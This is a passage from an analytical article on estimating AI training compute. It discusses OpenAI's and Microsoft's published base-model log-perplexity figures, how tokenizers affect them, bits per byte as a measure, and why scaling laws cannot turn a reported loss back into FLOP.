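The first row is more plausible. It uses the figure that *MAI-Thinking-1* reports for the same type of chip, and it implies less than twice the 30 trillion tokens used for the previous model. But Microsoft may have improved its software since then. The number of chips and the duration are public, so most of the remaining uncertainty is in utilisation, and the pretraining estimate is probably accurate to within a factor of two. Post-training wasn't finished when Microsoft announced the model in October, so the final total will be higher.

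### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence about its pretraining. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's base models predict text they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect prediction of every token would score 0. The table converts each figure into an average probability (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

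| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI says its latest models have losses below 0.8 and expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. It attributes a steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to automation.

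OpenAI also published a plot of its models' loss. According to an interpretation in the newsletter thezvi, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. If this interpretation is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

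This is the closest thing to a later confirmation of an outside estimate. Epoch AI had inferred in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If that was right, one would expect GPT-5 to have a weaker base model. The plot also fits SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. The plot can't confirm either claim outright, because two models with the same loss may have used different amounts of compute.

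According to the newsletter thezvi, Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The newsletter calls this doubtful but possible, partly because OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data.

Another concern is that OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o, from the cl100k used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k. A tokenizer that splits text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the plot could hide some real progress after GPT-4. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that correcting for tokenizers changes perplexity by more than 20% for some models. A 20% change in perplexity is 0.18 in log-perplexity, more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model. OpenAI's two tokenizers may differ by much less, but the improvements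 at issue are also small.

### Microsoft's comparable figure

Microsoft responded within a day, according to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, apparently the same model as MAI-Base-2, and said it was close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is unusually clean because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set and both companies use the same tokenizer.

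For developers with other tokenizers, Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* already used for base models. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text, so the number of tokens drops out:

bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

For example, suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,200-byte file into 300 tokens and another splits it into 400. A model with a loss of 0.90 per token on the first version predicts the file as well as a model with a loss of 0.675 per token on the second, because both losses equal 0.32 bits per byte. Their log-perplexities alone would make the second model look far better.

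### Why a loss cannot be turned back into FLOP

A scaling law predicts loss from compute. The main obstacle to using it in reverse, to estimate compute from a published loss, is that the answer depends heavily on the irreducible loss, or floor, which OpenAI says it doesn't know for its test set. The table shows how much more compute a model would need to go from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.80 with unchanged methods, if the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, close to the 2022 scaling law used earlier.

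| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, before and after | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 → 0.80 | 2.4 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 → 0.30 | 8 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 → 0.15 | 39 times |

Training methods also change. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-Base-2 uses pretraining FLOP 4 to 12 times as efficiently as DeepSeek-V4's larger base model. Microsoft is describing its own product, but even a fourfold gain would outweigh most differences in hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol's base model has about the same loss as MAI-Base-2. If MAI-Base-2 took 2.6e25 FLOP and OpenAI's methods were equally efficient, Sol's pretraining took about as much. If OpenAI's methods were 4 to 12 times less efficient, it took 1.1e26 to 3.2e26 FLOP.

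The training data matter too. A developer can lower a model's loss on a codebase by training it on more code, without using more compute. OpenAI notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 do poorly on this test because of their training data. The balance between parameters and data also affects the result, since a small model trained for a long time can match a larger model's loss while using a different total amount of compute.

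Finally, the figures cover only base models. OpenAI points out that training a model to reason makes it much more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. The plot would therefore look the same whether or not OpenAI increased RL compute a hundredfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.
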